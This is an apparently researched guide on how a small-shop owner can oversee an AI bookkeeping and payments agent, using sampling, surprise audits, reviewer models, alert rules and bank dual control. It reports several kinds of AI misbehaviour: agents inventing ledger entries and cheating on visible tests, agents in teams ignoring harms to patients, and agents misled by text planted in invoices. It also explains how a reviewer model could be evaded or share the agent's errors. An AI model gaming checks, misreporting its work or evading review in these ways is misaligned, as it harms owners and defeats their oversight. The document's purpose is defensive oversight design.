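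An agent is more likely to invent an entry to make the books balance if the owner accepts any month that balances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments did not involve bookkeeping, but they suggest that an invented entry in last month's ledger could lead the agent to invent another this month. The owner should tell the agent to put any unexplained difference in an account labeled "unexplained" and report it, and should correct invented entries as soon as they are found.

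#### A year of one company's books

In mid-2025, the AI research team Penrose Labs tested how well leading models could keep the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Its test, AccountingBench, used a year of the company's financial data and compared the models' balances with a certified accountant's. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. The models' errors compounded over the year until the balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

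The models put some transactions in the wrong category. They also recorded some before they had worked out what the source data meant, and then had trouble correcting them. Once errors had built up, the models' reasoning became confused and they stopped trying to fix the errors, which introduced more.

Bookkeeping is prone to repeated errors because each month's work builds on the last. Suppose the shop's agent records a $600 refund from a supplier as a sale in January. In February it looks up how it treated the last refund and repeats the error. The bank balance is correct throughout, but the shop's recorded sales are too high and the owner may pay the wrong amount of sales tax. An owner who checked January carefully and saw no problem would be wrong to check later months less carefully.

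#### Newer models on harder tasks

The models in Penrose's test are now out of date, but their successors still made many mistakes on a 2026 benchmark. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks at ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved the tasks and set an average of about 14 criteria for each.

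The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt. The models rarely got everything right, and hardly ever did so repeatedly:

| Result over eight attempts at each task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Best model fully solved it at least once | 21.5% |
| Best model fully solved it every time | 2.6% |
| No model ever fully solved it | 58% |

About seven in ten failures by the top three models were errors in reasoning. A model might notice a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of the final entry or contradict it. An owner who reads only the finished books would miss the warning, because it is in the agent's working notes. Claude Fable 5 met only 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task, so an owner who sets a low budget may get much worse bookkeeping than the headline score indicates.

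Accountants designed these tasks to a professional standard, and much of a small shop's bookkeeping is easier. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports on simpler tests by DualEntry, which sells accounting software. An engineer there said a model could score 92% at choosing the right account for a bank charge but only 30–40% at writing a multi-line journal entry. Models that were good at arithmetic tended to score above 90% on bank reconciliation. An owner with limited time should therefore check most carefully the entries the agent wrote itself, such as corrections and month-end adjustments.

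### Checking the bank's own list

The best evidence available to the shop's owner is the bank's list of payments, as long as it doesn't pass through the agent. Monday is a good time to check it, before the owner tops up the payments account, because the owner can then delay the next $12,000 if there is a problem. In an average week the list has about 70 payments, three or four of them above $500.

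1. Download the list from the bank with the owner's own login, and make sure that its opening balance equals last week's closing balance.
2. Compare every payment above $500 with the order, the invoice and some proof that the goods arrived. Check the account number against the owner's own record.
3. Number the remaining payments, draw five with a random number generator, and check them in the same way.
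4. If one is wrong, stop the agent's payments until the cause is clear, then check everything else it paid to that supplier.

This takes just under half an hour at three minutes a payment. The owner should draw the numbers personally, because an agent that chooses the sample could leave out the payments it handled badly. The proof of delivery should also come from a source other than the agent, such as the courier's website or a look at the shelf.

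#### How many payments to sample

If a share p of the payments is faulty, the chance that one random payment is sound is 1 − p. The chance that n random payments are all sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fault is:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of payments that are faulty | Sample of 10 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |
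| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |

The formula treats the sample as a small part of a very long list. When the owner draws a large part of a short list, the chance of drawing a faulty item is slightly higher than the formula gives. If six of the shop's 285 smaller payments in a month were faulty, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 69% of the time, compared with the formula's 65%.

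Sampling is good at finding errors that an agent repeats, such as regularly misreading one supplier's invoices, but it can take months. If 2% of payments are faulty, an owner who checks five a week has about a 33% chance of finding at least one faulty payment in four weeks (20 payments), 73% in 13 weeks (65 payments), and over 99% in a year.

Sampling often misses a fault that happens only once. If one payment among 1,000 is bad, a sample of 50 will find it only 5% of the time. The owner therefore checks every payment above $500, so a faulty payment that escapes the sample can cost no more than $500, and most would cost far less.

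If the owner checks 50 random payments and finds nothing wrong, the fault rate could still be nearly 6%. By the same formula, a rate that high would produce a sample of 50 with no faults about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 2% with the same confidence, the owner would need to find no faults in 149 random payments.

All these figures assume that the owner recognizes a faulty payment on seeing it. With 2% of payments faulty and a sample of 50, an owner who noticed 80% of faults would find at least one 55% of the time. An owner who noticed only 14%, like Anthropic's testers, would find one 13% of the time. An owner is therefore more likely to find a fault by checking ten payments properly than by glancing at 50.

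#### Faults that a random sample misses

A duplicate payment can look fine by itself because there is a real invoice behind it. The owner would notice it only if they picked both payments to check or remembered the first. Sorting the bank's list by supplier and amount in a spreadsheet is easier and puts duplicates next to each other. It also shows any series of payments just below $500 to the same supplier, which may mean the agent split a larger bill and so avoided asking for approval.

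An owner who starts from the bank's list also can't find a bill that the agent never paid, or a customer's payment that never arrived. To find these, the owner has to start from the goods and look for the matching payments in the bank's list. They could check a few deliveries on the shelf and a few parcels that the shop sent.

### Surprise checks by the owner

A check on a fixed day leaves a predictable gap. A fraudster with access to the shop's mailbox might notice that the owner goes through the bank's list every Monday morning, and send a false invoice that the agent will pay that afternoon. The owner would not see the payment for almost a week, and by then the money could be gone.

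Surprise audits were associated with shorter frauds in ACFE's study. An unannounced check is unlikely to deter an AI agent, but it can find problems that a scheduled check misses. If the agent adjusts ledger entries at the end of each month to make them agree, a check on the 17th shows the entries before those adjustments.

The owner can choose days at random by rolling a die each working morning and checking the work when it shows a six. Checks will then happen about once every six working days, with a 3% chance of going 20 working days without one. The owner should keep the plan out of any calendar or mailbox that the agent can read, and should not ask the agent to prepare anything for a check.

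A surprise check can be much shorter than the Monday one. The owner might look at that day's payments on the bank's website, or reconcile the past week by hand and compare the result with the agent's. The owner can also call one supplier, using a number from an earlier order, and ask how much the shop owes. If the supplier says $1,300 and the ledger shows no debt, the owner has found a problem that would not show up in balanced books.

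## Using a second AI system as the reviewer

In an average week, the shop's owner checks eight or nine of about 70 payments. A second AI system could read all 70 in place of the missing colleague, but its value depends on how many of the first agent's mistakes it catches, and the two systems may overlook the same ones. Programmers already face this problem. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

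### GitHub's approval rules

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project as a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. A project can require one or more approvals before merging, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests. GitHub's AI system, Copilot, has an agent that can write a change and open the pull request itself. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if you ask Copilot for a change, your approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it.

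Without this rule, a programmer could easily get around the approval requirement by telling Copilot what to write, then approving the result as if a colleague had written it.

Copilot can also review pull requests, but its reviews did not count as approvals until September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that administrators could let Copilot give approvals that count. Each review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which affects merging only if an administrator has turned approvals on. A separate setting, described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, controls whether automated jobs that run on the agent's code, and may have access to passwords, need approval.

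| Step | By default | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reviews a change | It leaves a comment that does not count as an approval | Let it give an approval that counts |
| Copilot approves files | It cannot approve any | Choose which file paths it may approve |
| Someone adds code after Copilot's approval | The approval lapses | Have Copilot review each addition automatically |
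| Automated jobs run on the agent's code | A person must start them | Let them start immediately |

It is less clear whether Copilot's reviewer can approve code that Copilot's own agent wrote. GitHub has extended full reviews to the agent's pull requests. According to its documentation, Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", and a teammate may approve the agent's code. Read literally, this would let Copilot approve its own agent's work, but GitHub neither confirms this nor rules it out. A developer can find out by having the agent make a harmless change in a test project, letting Copilot approve it, and checking whether GitHub marks the requirement as met.

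The old rule left sole developers with no good way to require approvals, because nobody else could give one. They could leave the requirement off or override it, since GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says owners and administrators can merge without any approval. Copilot's approvals are available on individual plans, so a sole developer may now be able to meet the requirement. But the same person turns the approvals on, chooses which files they cover and can still merge a change that Copilot has not approved, so the arrangement may restrain the agent but not a developer who wants to bypass it.

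#### Is it a second pair of eyes?

There is a reasonable case for using a second AI system as the reviewer. Copilot's reviewer is a separate product with its own prompts, and it looks at the rest of the project as well as the change. It may catch a bug the developer would have missed, and fatigue does not affect its reviews after 50 pull requests. GitHub estimates that a quick review costs $0.05 to $1 and a more thorough one $0.25 to $5, much less than an hour of another programmer's time.

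The case against using a second AI system as the reviewer is that it depends too much on the work it reviews. The reviewer reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so an agent that edits the instruction file also changes the instructions for its own review. GitHub uses that branch so developers can test new instructions before merging them. The agent and the reviewer also share settings for connecting to outside tools, so a faulty connection could mislead both.

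GitHub uses a mix of models for reviews and does not let customers switch them, so a developer cannot make sure the reviewer runs on a different model from the agent. The reviewer also skips some files, including some that list the outside software a project uses, so it might miss a wrong package that the agent added.

GitHub tells users to supplement Copilot's review with a human one. Copilot's review is useful, but a sole developer should not count it as review by a second person. The developer can reduce some of the problems by personally reading changes to instruction files and package lists instead of letting Copilot approve them.

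### What a reviewing model needs

The weaknesses in GitHub's arrangement suggest how the shop's owner should set up a reviewer. Suppose the first agent schedules every payment 48 hours ahead, and a second model checks the scheduled payments each evening. It needs four things:

| The reviewer needs | In the online shop | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instructions | The owner writes them and keeps them under the owner's login | The first agent edits them, by mistake or because of planted text |
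| Its own access to source documents | It can read the bank's list, the orders and the courier's delivery records | It checks the agent's copy, which contains the agent's error |
| No need to trust the agent's messages | It works out what the shop owes before seeing the agent's figure | It accepts "matches the order" as proof |
| A power to block that the agent cannot change | It can put a payment on hold, and only the owner can release it | The agent lifts the hold or pays by another route |

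The reviewer should have no power to pay anyone, add a supplier or raise a limit. Then, if planted text fools the reviewer, the worst it can do is miss a bad payment that would have gone through without a reviewer, or hold a good one. A reviewer that could also release payments above $500 would be more dangerous, because an attacker who fooled both models could get a payment through that would otherwise have needed the owner's approval.

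A missing review should stop the payment, as should an unanswered request for approval. Otherwise, if the second model crashes or runs out of credit, every payment goes through unreviewed and the owner may not notice for weeks.

Even with its own documents, the reviewer has to read the supplier's invoice, so text planted there can mislead it too. It should therefore compare the account number with the owner's record of suppliers and never accept a new number from an invoice.

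#### A new conversation

The easiest way to get a second review is to ask the first agent, when it finishes, whether it made any mistakes, but this is probably also the worst way. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as judges of code and other actions. In some tests, the model judged an action in the conversation where it had just taken it. In others, a user presented the same action for assessment in a new conversation.

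The models were generally more lenient about their own work in the conversation where they had produced it. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. In another, Khullar and colleagues found that a randomly chosen working piece of code outscored a faulty one about 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated its code in the same reply that produced it. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help.

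Merely telling a model that it had written the code did little to make its review more lenient. The leniency came mainly from reviewing the code in the same conversation where the model had written it, so an owner can avoid much of it by starting a new conversation for the review. The reviewer should get the order, the invoice and the delivery record, but not the agent's account of what it did.

A new conversation may not help as much in every task. In a different experiment, Song (2026) found in *When Does a Second Model Help* that a model reviewing its own work scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The score combines the share of real errors the reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. The owner should still use a new conversation, since starting one takes almost no effort.

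### How often models make the same mistakes

The same model may misread an invoice in the same way even in a new conversation. Different models also have correlated errors, so a different model may repeat the mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. Pairs from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

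The most extreme pair of models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Neither company has publicly stated a connection between the models. Using a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

This percentage does not fit the two-check formula, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. But it matters to an owner who compares two answers. Suppose a supplier's bill is for $408, the agent reads $840 and the reviewer reads $480. Both are wrong, but the owner can see that they disagree and check the bill. If both read $840, the owner sees no disagreement and has no reason to check.

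Models also tend to give higher grades to answers from models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen grader marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a rival company's model, although the rival model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

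Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, so upgrading both the agent and the reviewer may still reduce the number the reviewer misses. But the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the agent's remaining mistakes than you would expect from its accuracy.

#### Counting the independent votes

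If one reviewer is not enough, an owner might think of asking several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each judged. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In this case r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two models are worth about 1.4 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6.

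A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

The exact number of votes in Kohli's test will not carry over to invoices, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, and whether a delivery note lists 50 boards or 60 is a much clearer question. But other tests also found that AI judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models judging which of two answers was better were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and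 found that their errors were also correlated.

Three approvals from three models should therefore make an owner only a little more confident than one approval would. The owner would probably gain more from spending half an hour with the bank statement than from paying for the third model.

### Whether another vendor's model helps

Another vendor's model can help, but only if it is a good reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that same model, in new sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model, GPT-5.4, found 56.7%, about 21 more errors for the same number of reviews.

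The two models found partly different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Song worked alone, and the original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist, so nobody can check how accurately Song's files record them. Even if the numbers are right, the best pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

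A second model can also make things worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and then a reviewer read it and submitted a final version without being able to run it. The table shows how many final programs passed the tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
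|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude, the better model, reviewed Codex's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5. Codex's review of Claude's programs fixed 3 and broke 13, leaving them worse overall.

Using the stronger model as the agent may be simpler and cheaper than having it review a weaker one. Claude alone cost about $0.23 per problem, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer cost $0.44 and passed slightly fewer tests. Both companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, but the same comparison is worth making before pairing any two models.

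Codex could break Claude's programs because it was allowed to rewrite them. The shop's reviewer can only put payments on hold, so its mistakes appear as false alarms instead. Suppose six of the 300 monthly payments are faulty. A reviewer that catches half of them and wrongly holds 5% of the sound ones will hold about 18 payments, only three of them faulty. Checking all 18 would take the owner just under an hour. If the reviewer wrongly held 20%, there would be about 62 holds, and the owner would soon start releasing them without looking.

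#### Testing a pair of models

Most of this evidence comes from code, general knowledge or short texts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software is unusual because programs can check it automatically and errors surface quickly. A false invoice produces no error message when the shop pays it, so the owner has good reason to test the agent and the reviewer on the shop's own documents.

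1. Copy 40 old invoices, with their orders and delivery records, and put one fault in each, such as a wrong quantity, price or account number.
2. Mix them with 40 sound ones and give all 80 to the agent, with its access to the bank switched off.
3. Give the same 80 to the reviewer in a new conversation, without the agent's answers.
4. Count the faulty invoices that both approved, and the sound ones that the reviewer held.

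For example, the agent and the reviewer might each miss ten of the 40 faulty invoices. If their errors were unrelated, about two or three invoices would get past both. If six got past both, the reviewer would have caught only four of the agent's ten misses, and the pair would have let through 15% of the faulty invoices.

A small test is better at exposing a bad reviewer than at proving that a reviewer is good. Even if the reviewer catches all ten faults that the agent missed, its true miss rate on such faults could still be as high as about 26%. The owner should put the faults into the invoices personally, since a model may choose faults that models find easy to catch. The test is worth repeating when either vendor changes its model.

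### Why a team of agents may check less

An owner could also build a team of agents, with one to make payments, one to keep the ledger, one to review their work and one to manage the rest. Each agent may leave the checking to the others, even though the team resembles the four-person joinery.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

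The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the catch rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How well a model behaves alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will behave in a team.

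Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did find that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

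#### What helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither adding reviewers nor using a group chat consistently brought their teams back to the level of a single agent. They tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe, and one agent became the safety lead, responsible for the whole result and allowed to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams up to about the single agents' level with every model. In the news task, it did the same for all but one model, where it closed only part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and two agents in a shop may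 behave differently from nine programmers.

This remedy conflicts with separation of duties because the safety lead could change anyone's work. The shop's owner can keep the useful part by making the reviewer responsible for the whole transaction, from the order to the bank's record, but allowing it only to put payments on hold. Nobody has tested this exact compromise. In PwC's story of the four agents, it would at least have made someone responsible for noticing that commissions exceeded revenue.

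The reviewer's instructions should describe the result the owner wants, such as "Hold any payment unless we ordered the goods, received them and have not already paid for them." If the reviewer is told only to "check that the invoice is correctly formatted," someone else has to check whether the payment is owed.

### An AI manager in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes putting one AI in charge of another at a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions.

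Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which partly replaced the discounts and gave up the whole price of the item.

Some of those refunds may have been justified, so an approval rate of roughly 89% does not prove that Cash was careless. But Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much as a manager and may even have been a hindrance. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, both were ready to sign, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

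The two agents could also distract each other from their jobs. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A reviewer that can only read documents and hold payments can't get drawn into such exchanges, which is another reason not to connect it to the agent by chat.

In another incident, an employee persuaded Claudius that colleagues had voted for a new name for the manager. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. In the shop, only a particular login should be able to release a held payment, so that nobody can gain that power by convincing an agent that they are in charge.

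Fixed procedures worked better than the manager. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which made its quotes more realistic. It also always showed Claudius what the shop had paid for each item, to reduce sales at a loss. Anthropic made many changes at once, including switching to newer models, so the project cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. Claudius never had direct access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase first.

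### Plain rules that share none of the model's mistakes

Some of these checks do not need a model. A spreadsheet can compare two account numbers, and white text on an invoice cannot change how it does this. Projects on GitHub can likewise supplement Copilot's review with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for problems using fixed rules. Administrators can block a merge until someone has dealt with what CodeQL finds.

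The shop's owner could download the bank's list of scheduled and completed payments and apply five rules:

| Alert | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The account number differs from the owner's record | A payment to the wrong account | A wrong number that the owner entered |
| The same supplier and amount appear twice in 45 days | A duplicate payment | A duplicate with a slightly different amount |
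| A payment is over three times the supplier's usual amount | $150 read as $1,500 | A small overcharge every week |
| Payments to one supplier exceed $500 in a week | A large bill split into smaller ones | A bill split over several weeks |
| A regular supplier has had no payment for 45 days | A bill that the agent never paid | An unpaid bill from an occasional supplier |

The last alert covers unpaid bills, which a payment-by-payment review misses. The rules can't check whether the goods arrived or whether the shop needed 60 rolls of tape. A model with the order and the delivery record can make a reasonable attempt at both.

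Fixed rules and a second model work well together. If the agent misreads the account number on an invoice, the second model may misread it too, but a rule that compares the number with the owner's record will catch the difference. Jing found that fixed rules also help against deliberate attacks. The owner can run the rules first, have the model read the payments that pass, and personally review any payment that either one holds.

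Rules also produce false alarms. If a courier charges the shop $150 every week, the duplicate alert will go off every week, and the owner will learn to ignore it. Rather than loosen the rule for every supplier, the owner should exempt that courier and watch for more than one payment to it in the same week.

A rule also shares the agent's mistakes if the agent wrote it. Many owners will ask the agent to write the spreadsheet formulas. This is sensible if the owner tests them and then keeps the file where the agent cannot edit it. The formulas should use the bank's list rather than the agent's ledger, because a payment missing from the ledger would never trigger an alert.

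The owner can test the alerts on a copy of the bank's list. Adding four made-up payments that should each trigger a different rule, and one that should trigger none, tests the first four rules. Deleting a regular supplier's recent payments tests the fifth. This is worth doing once a month, because the owner would otherwise have no way to tell a broken alert from a month without problems.

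## Bank approval rules and who bears the loss

The owner's alerts and reviewing model run on accounts the owner controls, so a thief with the owner's passwords could switch them off. A bank can instead enforce an approval rule on its own system. Under dual control, the bank's version of four-eyes review, one user enters a payment and another releases it. In the US, a business that turns down dual control may have to bear the loss if a thief gets into its account.

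### How dual control works

Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, writing for a US federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, describes one bank's system. In the online shop, it would work like this:

1. The first user logs in and enters a payment of $900 to the packaging supplier.
2. The bank's website puts the payment in a queue, and no money moves.
3. A second user logs in with a different user ID and password and looks at the queue.
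4. If the second user approves the payment, the website sends the order to the bank.

If a password is the only protection, a thief who steals it can send money as easily as the owner can. Under dual control, the thief can add a payment to the queue but needs a second login to release it. The attempt also leaves a warning, because the queue contains a payment that nobody at the business entered.

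The protection depends on how separate the two logins are. Wollman notes that about one in a few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks the link, and that two employees of the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. If each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of clicking, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of both clicking would be 1 in 9 million. The true chance is higher because the mistakes of colleagues who get the same convincing email are not fully independent. If one person keeps both logins on one computer, a single click can give the thief both, and the chance is 1 in 3,000 again.

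### The Choice Escrow case

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases closed. In 2009 it opened a trust account at BancorpSouth, from which its employees wired money to sellers through the bank's website. The bank offered four protections:

| Protection | What it did | Did Choice use it? |
|---|---|---|
| User ID and password | Identified each employee | Yes, for two employees |
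| Device check | Asked extra questions if the login came from an unfamiliar computer | Yes |
| Daily limit | Refused wires above a total that the customer set | No |
| Dual control | Held each wire until a second user released it | No, and Choice signed a waiver |

In November 2009, a business partner warned Choice about thieves who used a computer virus to steal bank logins and send money abroad. Jim Payne, Choice's director of business development, forwarded the warning to the bank and asked whether it could limit foreign wires. A bank employee replied that the bank could not block only foreign wires and recommended dual control. Payne declined dual control for the second time. He explained that a colleague, Paige Payne, was often in the office by herself, so it "would be really tough unless we all shared pass words".

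A Choice employee later fell for a scam email that infected the employee's computer with a virus of this kind. On March 17, 2010, a thief used the employee's login, imitated the computer to get past the device check, and wired $440,000 to Cyprus. Attempts to recover the money failed. Choice sued the bank and lost in both the district court and the Eighth Circuit.

The facts did not support Choice's argument that it had too few people for dual control. Paige Payne had no login, so nobody could have sent a wire while she was alone, with or without dual control. The two employees with logins both worked full time, and Choice usually knew the closing dates in advance, so one could have entered a wire in the morning and the other released it in the afternoon. Choice could also have given more employees logins.

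Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have looked for unusual payments. The thief had labeled the wire "invoice:equipment", an odd label for a company that holds money for house sales. Wollman replied that the bank's employees only routed payments that had already passed the security checks, and could not be expected to remember the business of each of its 400,000 customers. So an owner should not count on bank staff to notice a strange payment.

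A daily limit might not have prevented the theft from Choice. Choice had ordered at least one wire larger than the stolen $440,000, so a limit high enough for its largest sale would also have allowed the theft. Choice would have needed a lower limit that it raised for each big sale. A daily limit suits the online shop better because its payments are small and regular.

The theft may have cost Choice more than $440,000, because the Eighth Circuit also allowed the bank to seek its legal fees from Choice under a clause in their contract.

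### When the customer bears the loss

The court applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that governs payment orders from businesses. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it in nearly identical form. If a thief sends a payment in a customer's name, the bank normally bears the loss, but there are important exceptions. The text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-202* leads to four questions:

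1. Did the customer authorize the payment, or does the law of agency (the rules on when one party's acts bind another) make the customer responsible for it? If so, the customer bears the loss.
2. If not, did the bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, and did the bank follow it in good faith, along with any written limits from the customer? If not, the bank bears the loss.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable for this customer? If so, the customer bears the loss.
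4. Did the customer choose that procedure after refusing a reasonable one, and agree in writing to be bound by any payment that passed it? If so, the chosen procedure counts as reasonable even if it was weaker, and the customer bears the loss.

Choice lost because it had refused the procedure the bank offered and signed a waiver. A commercially reasonable procedure need not be the best available. To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

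A sole owner may be able to argue, as Choice could not, that dual control was unreasonable for them. The procedure a customer refused has to be reasonable for that particular customer, and dual control is much harder to arrange with one person than with two full-time employees. If a court agreed, the bank would have to defend the weaker procedure on its merits, which could be difficult because Wollman thought that a password and a device check alone might already have been inadequate in 2010. But the bank could reply that the owner should have given a relative or an accountant the second login. An owner would be unwise to sign a waiver in the hope of winning this argument later.

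Written limits are more dependable. Payne had only asked whether the bank could restrict foreign wires, so the court did not treat his email as an instruction. The shop's owner could instead instruct the bank in writing to pay only listed suppliers. If the bank agreed but then let a thief pay someone else, it could not show that it had followed the owner's instructions and would probably bear the loss. A bank does not have to follow an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on, so the owner should get the bank's acceptance in writing.

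A customer who uses dual control will probably still bear the loss if a thief gets hold of both logins and the bank has followed the procedure. Dual control is worth having because it makes the theft less likely.

### Who could hold the second login

A sole owner could hold both logins, give one to the agent, or give one to a trusted outsider. Some of these arrangements add real protection, while others only put two names in the bank's records:

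| Who enters payments | Who releases them | If a thief steals one login | If the agent prepares a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owner, on the same computer | Little protection, because the thief can probably steal both | Little, if the owner copies the agent's figures twice |
| Owner | Owner, on a separate phone | Good protection | Little, for the same reason |
| Agent | Agent, with both logins | Little protection | None |
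| Owner | Agent | Weak, because the thief may fool the agent | Weak, because the agent checks its own figures |
| Agent | Owner | Good, if the owner's login can only release payments | Good, if the owner opens the documents |
| Agent | Trusted outsider | Good protection | Some, mostly against unfamiliar payees |

#### One person with two logins

Two logins on separate devices protect the owner against the kind of theft that Choice suffered. A virus on the office computer might capture the first login, but the thief would still need the second one, which the owner uses only on a phone. The phone should not hold the first password or receive codes that reset it.

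Two logins do nothing about the owner's own mistakes, because an owner who types the wrong account number may well approve it too.

#### The agent as one of the two users

The shop would benefit most from having the agent enter payments and the owner release them. If planted text fools the agent, the false payment waits in the queue. The owner would still release only payments above $500, and the agent would pay smaller bills from its separate account. If the bank can't set a threshold for dual control, the owner could make the large payments from the main account, where every payment needs a release.

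If the owner's login can both enter and release payments, or can turn off dual control, a thief who steals it can send money without a second login. Some banks may let the owner use a restricted login every day and keep a separate administrator login for changing users and limits.

The protection is much weaker if the owner enters payments and the agent releases them. A thief with the owner's login could enter a $1,900 payment to a made-up supplier, then email the agent an invoice for the same amount. The agent would find a matching invoice and might release the payment. If the agent also runs on the owner's computer, one virus could capture both logins.

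Giving the agent both logins is the worst option. The bank's records would show one user entering each payment and another releasing it, although the agent did both. The bank would have followed the procedure, so it would have a strong case for refusing a refund.

#### A trusted outsider

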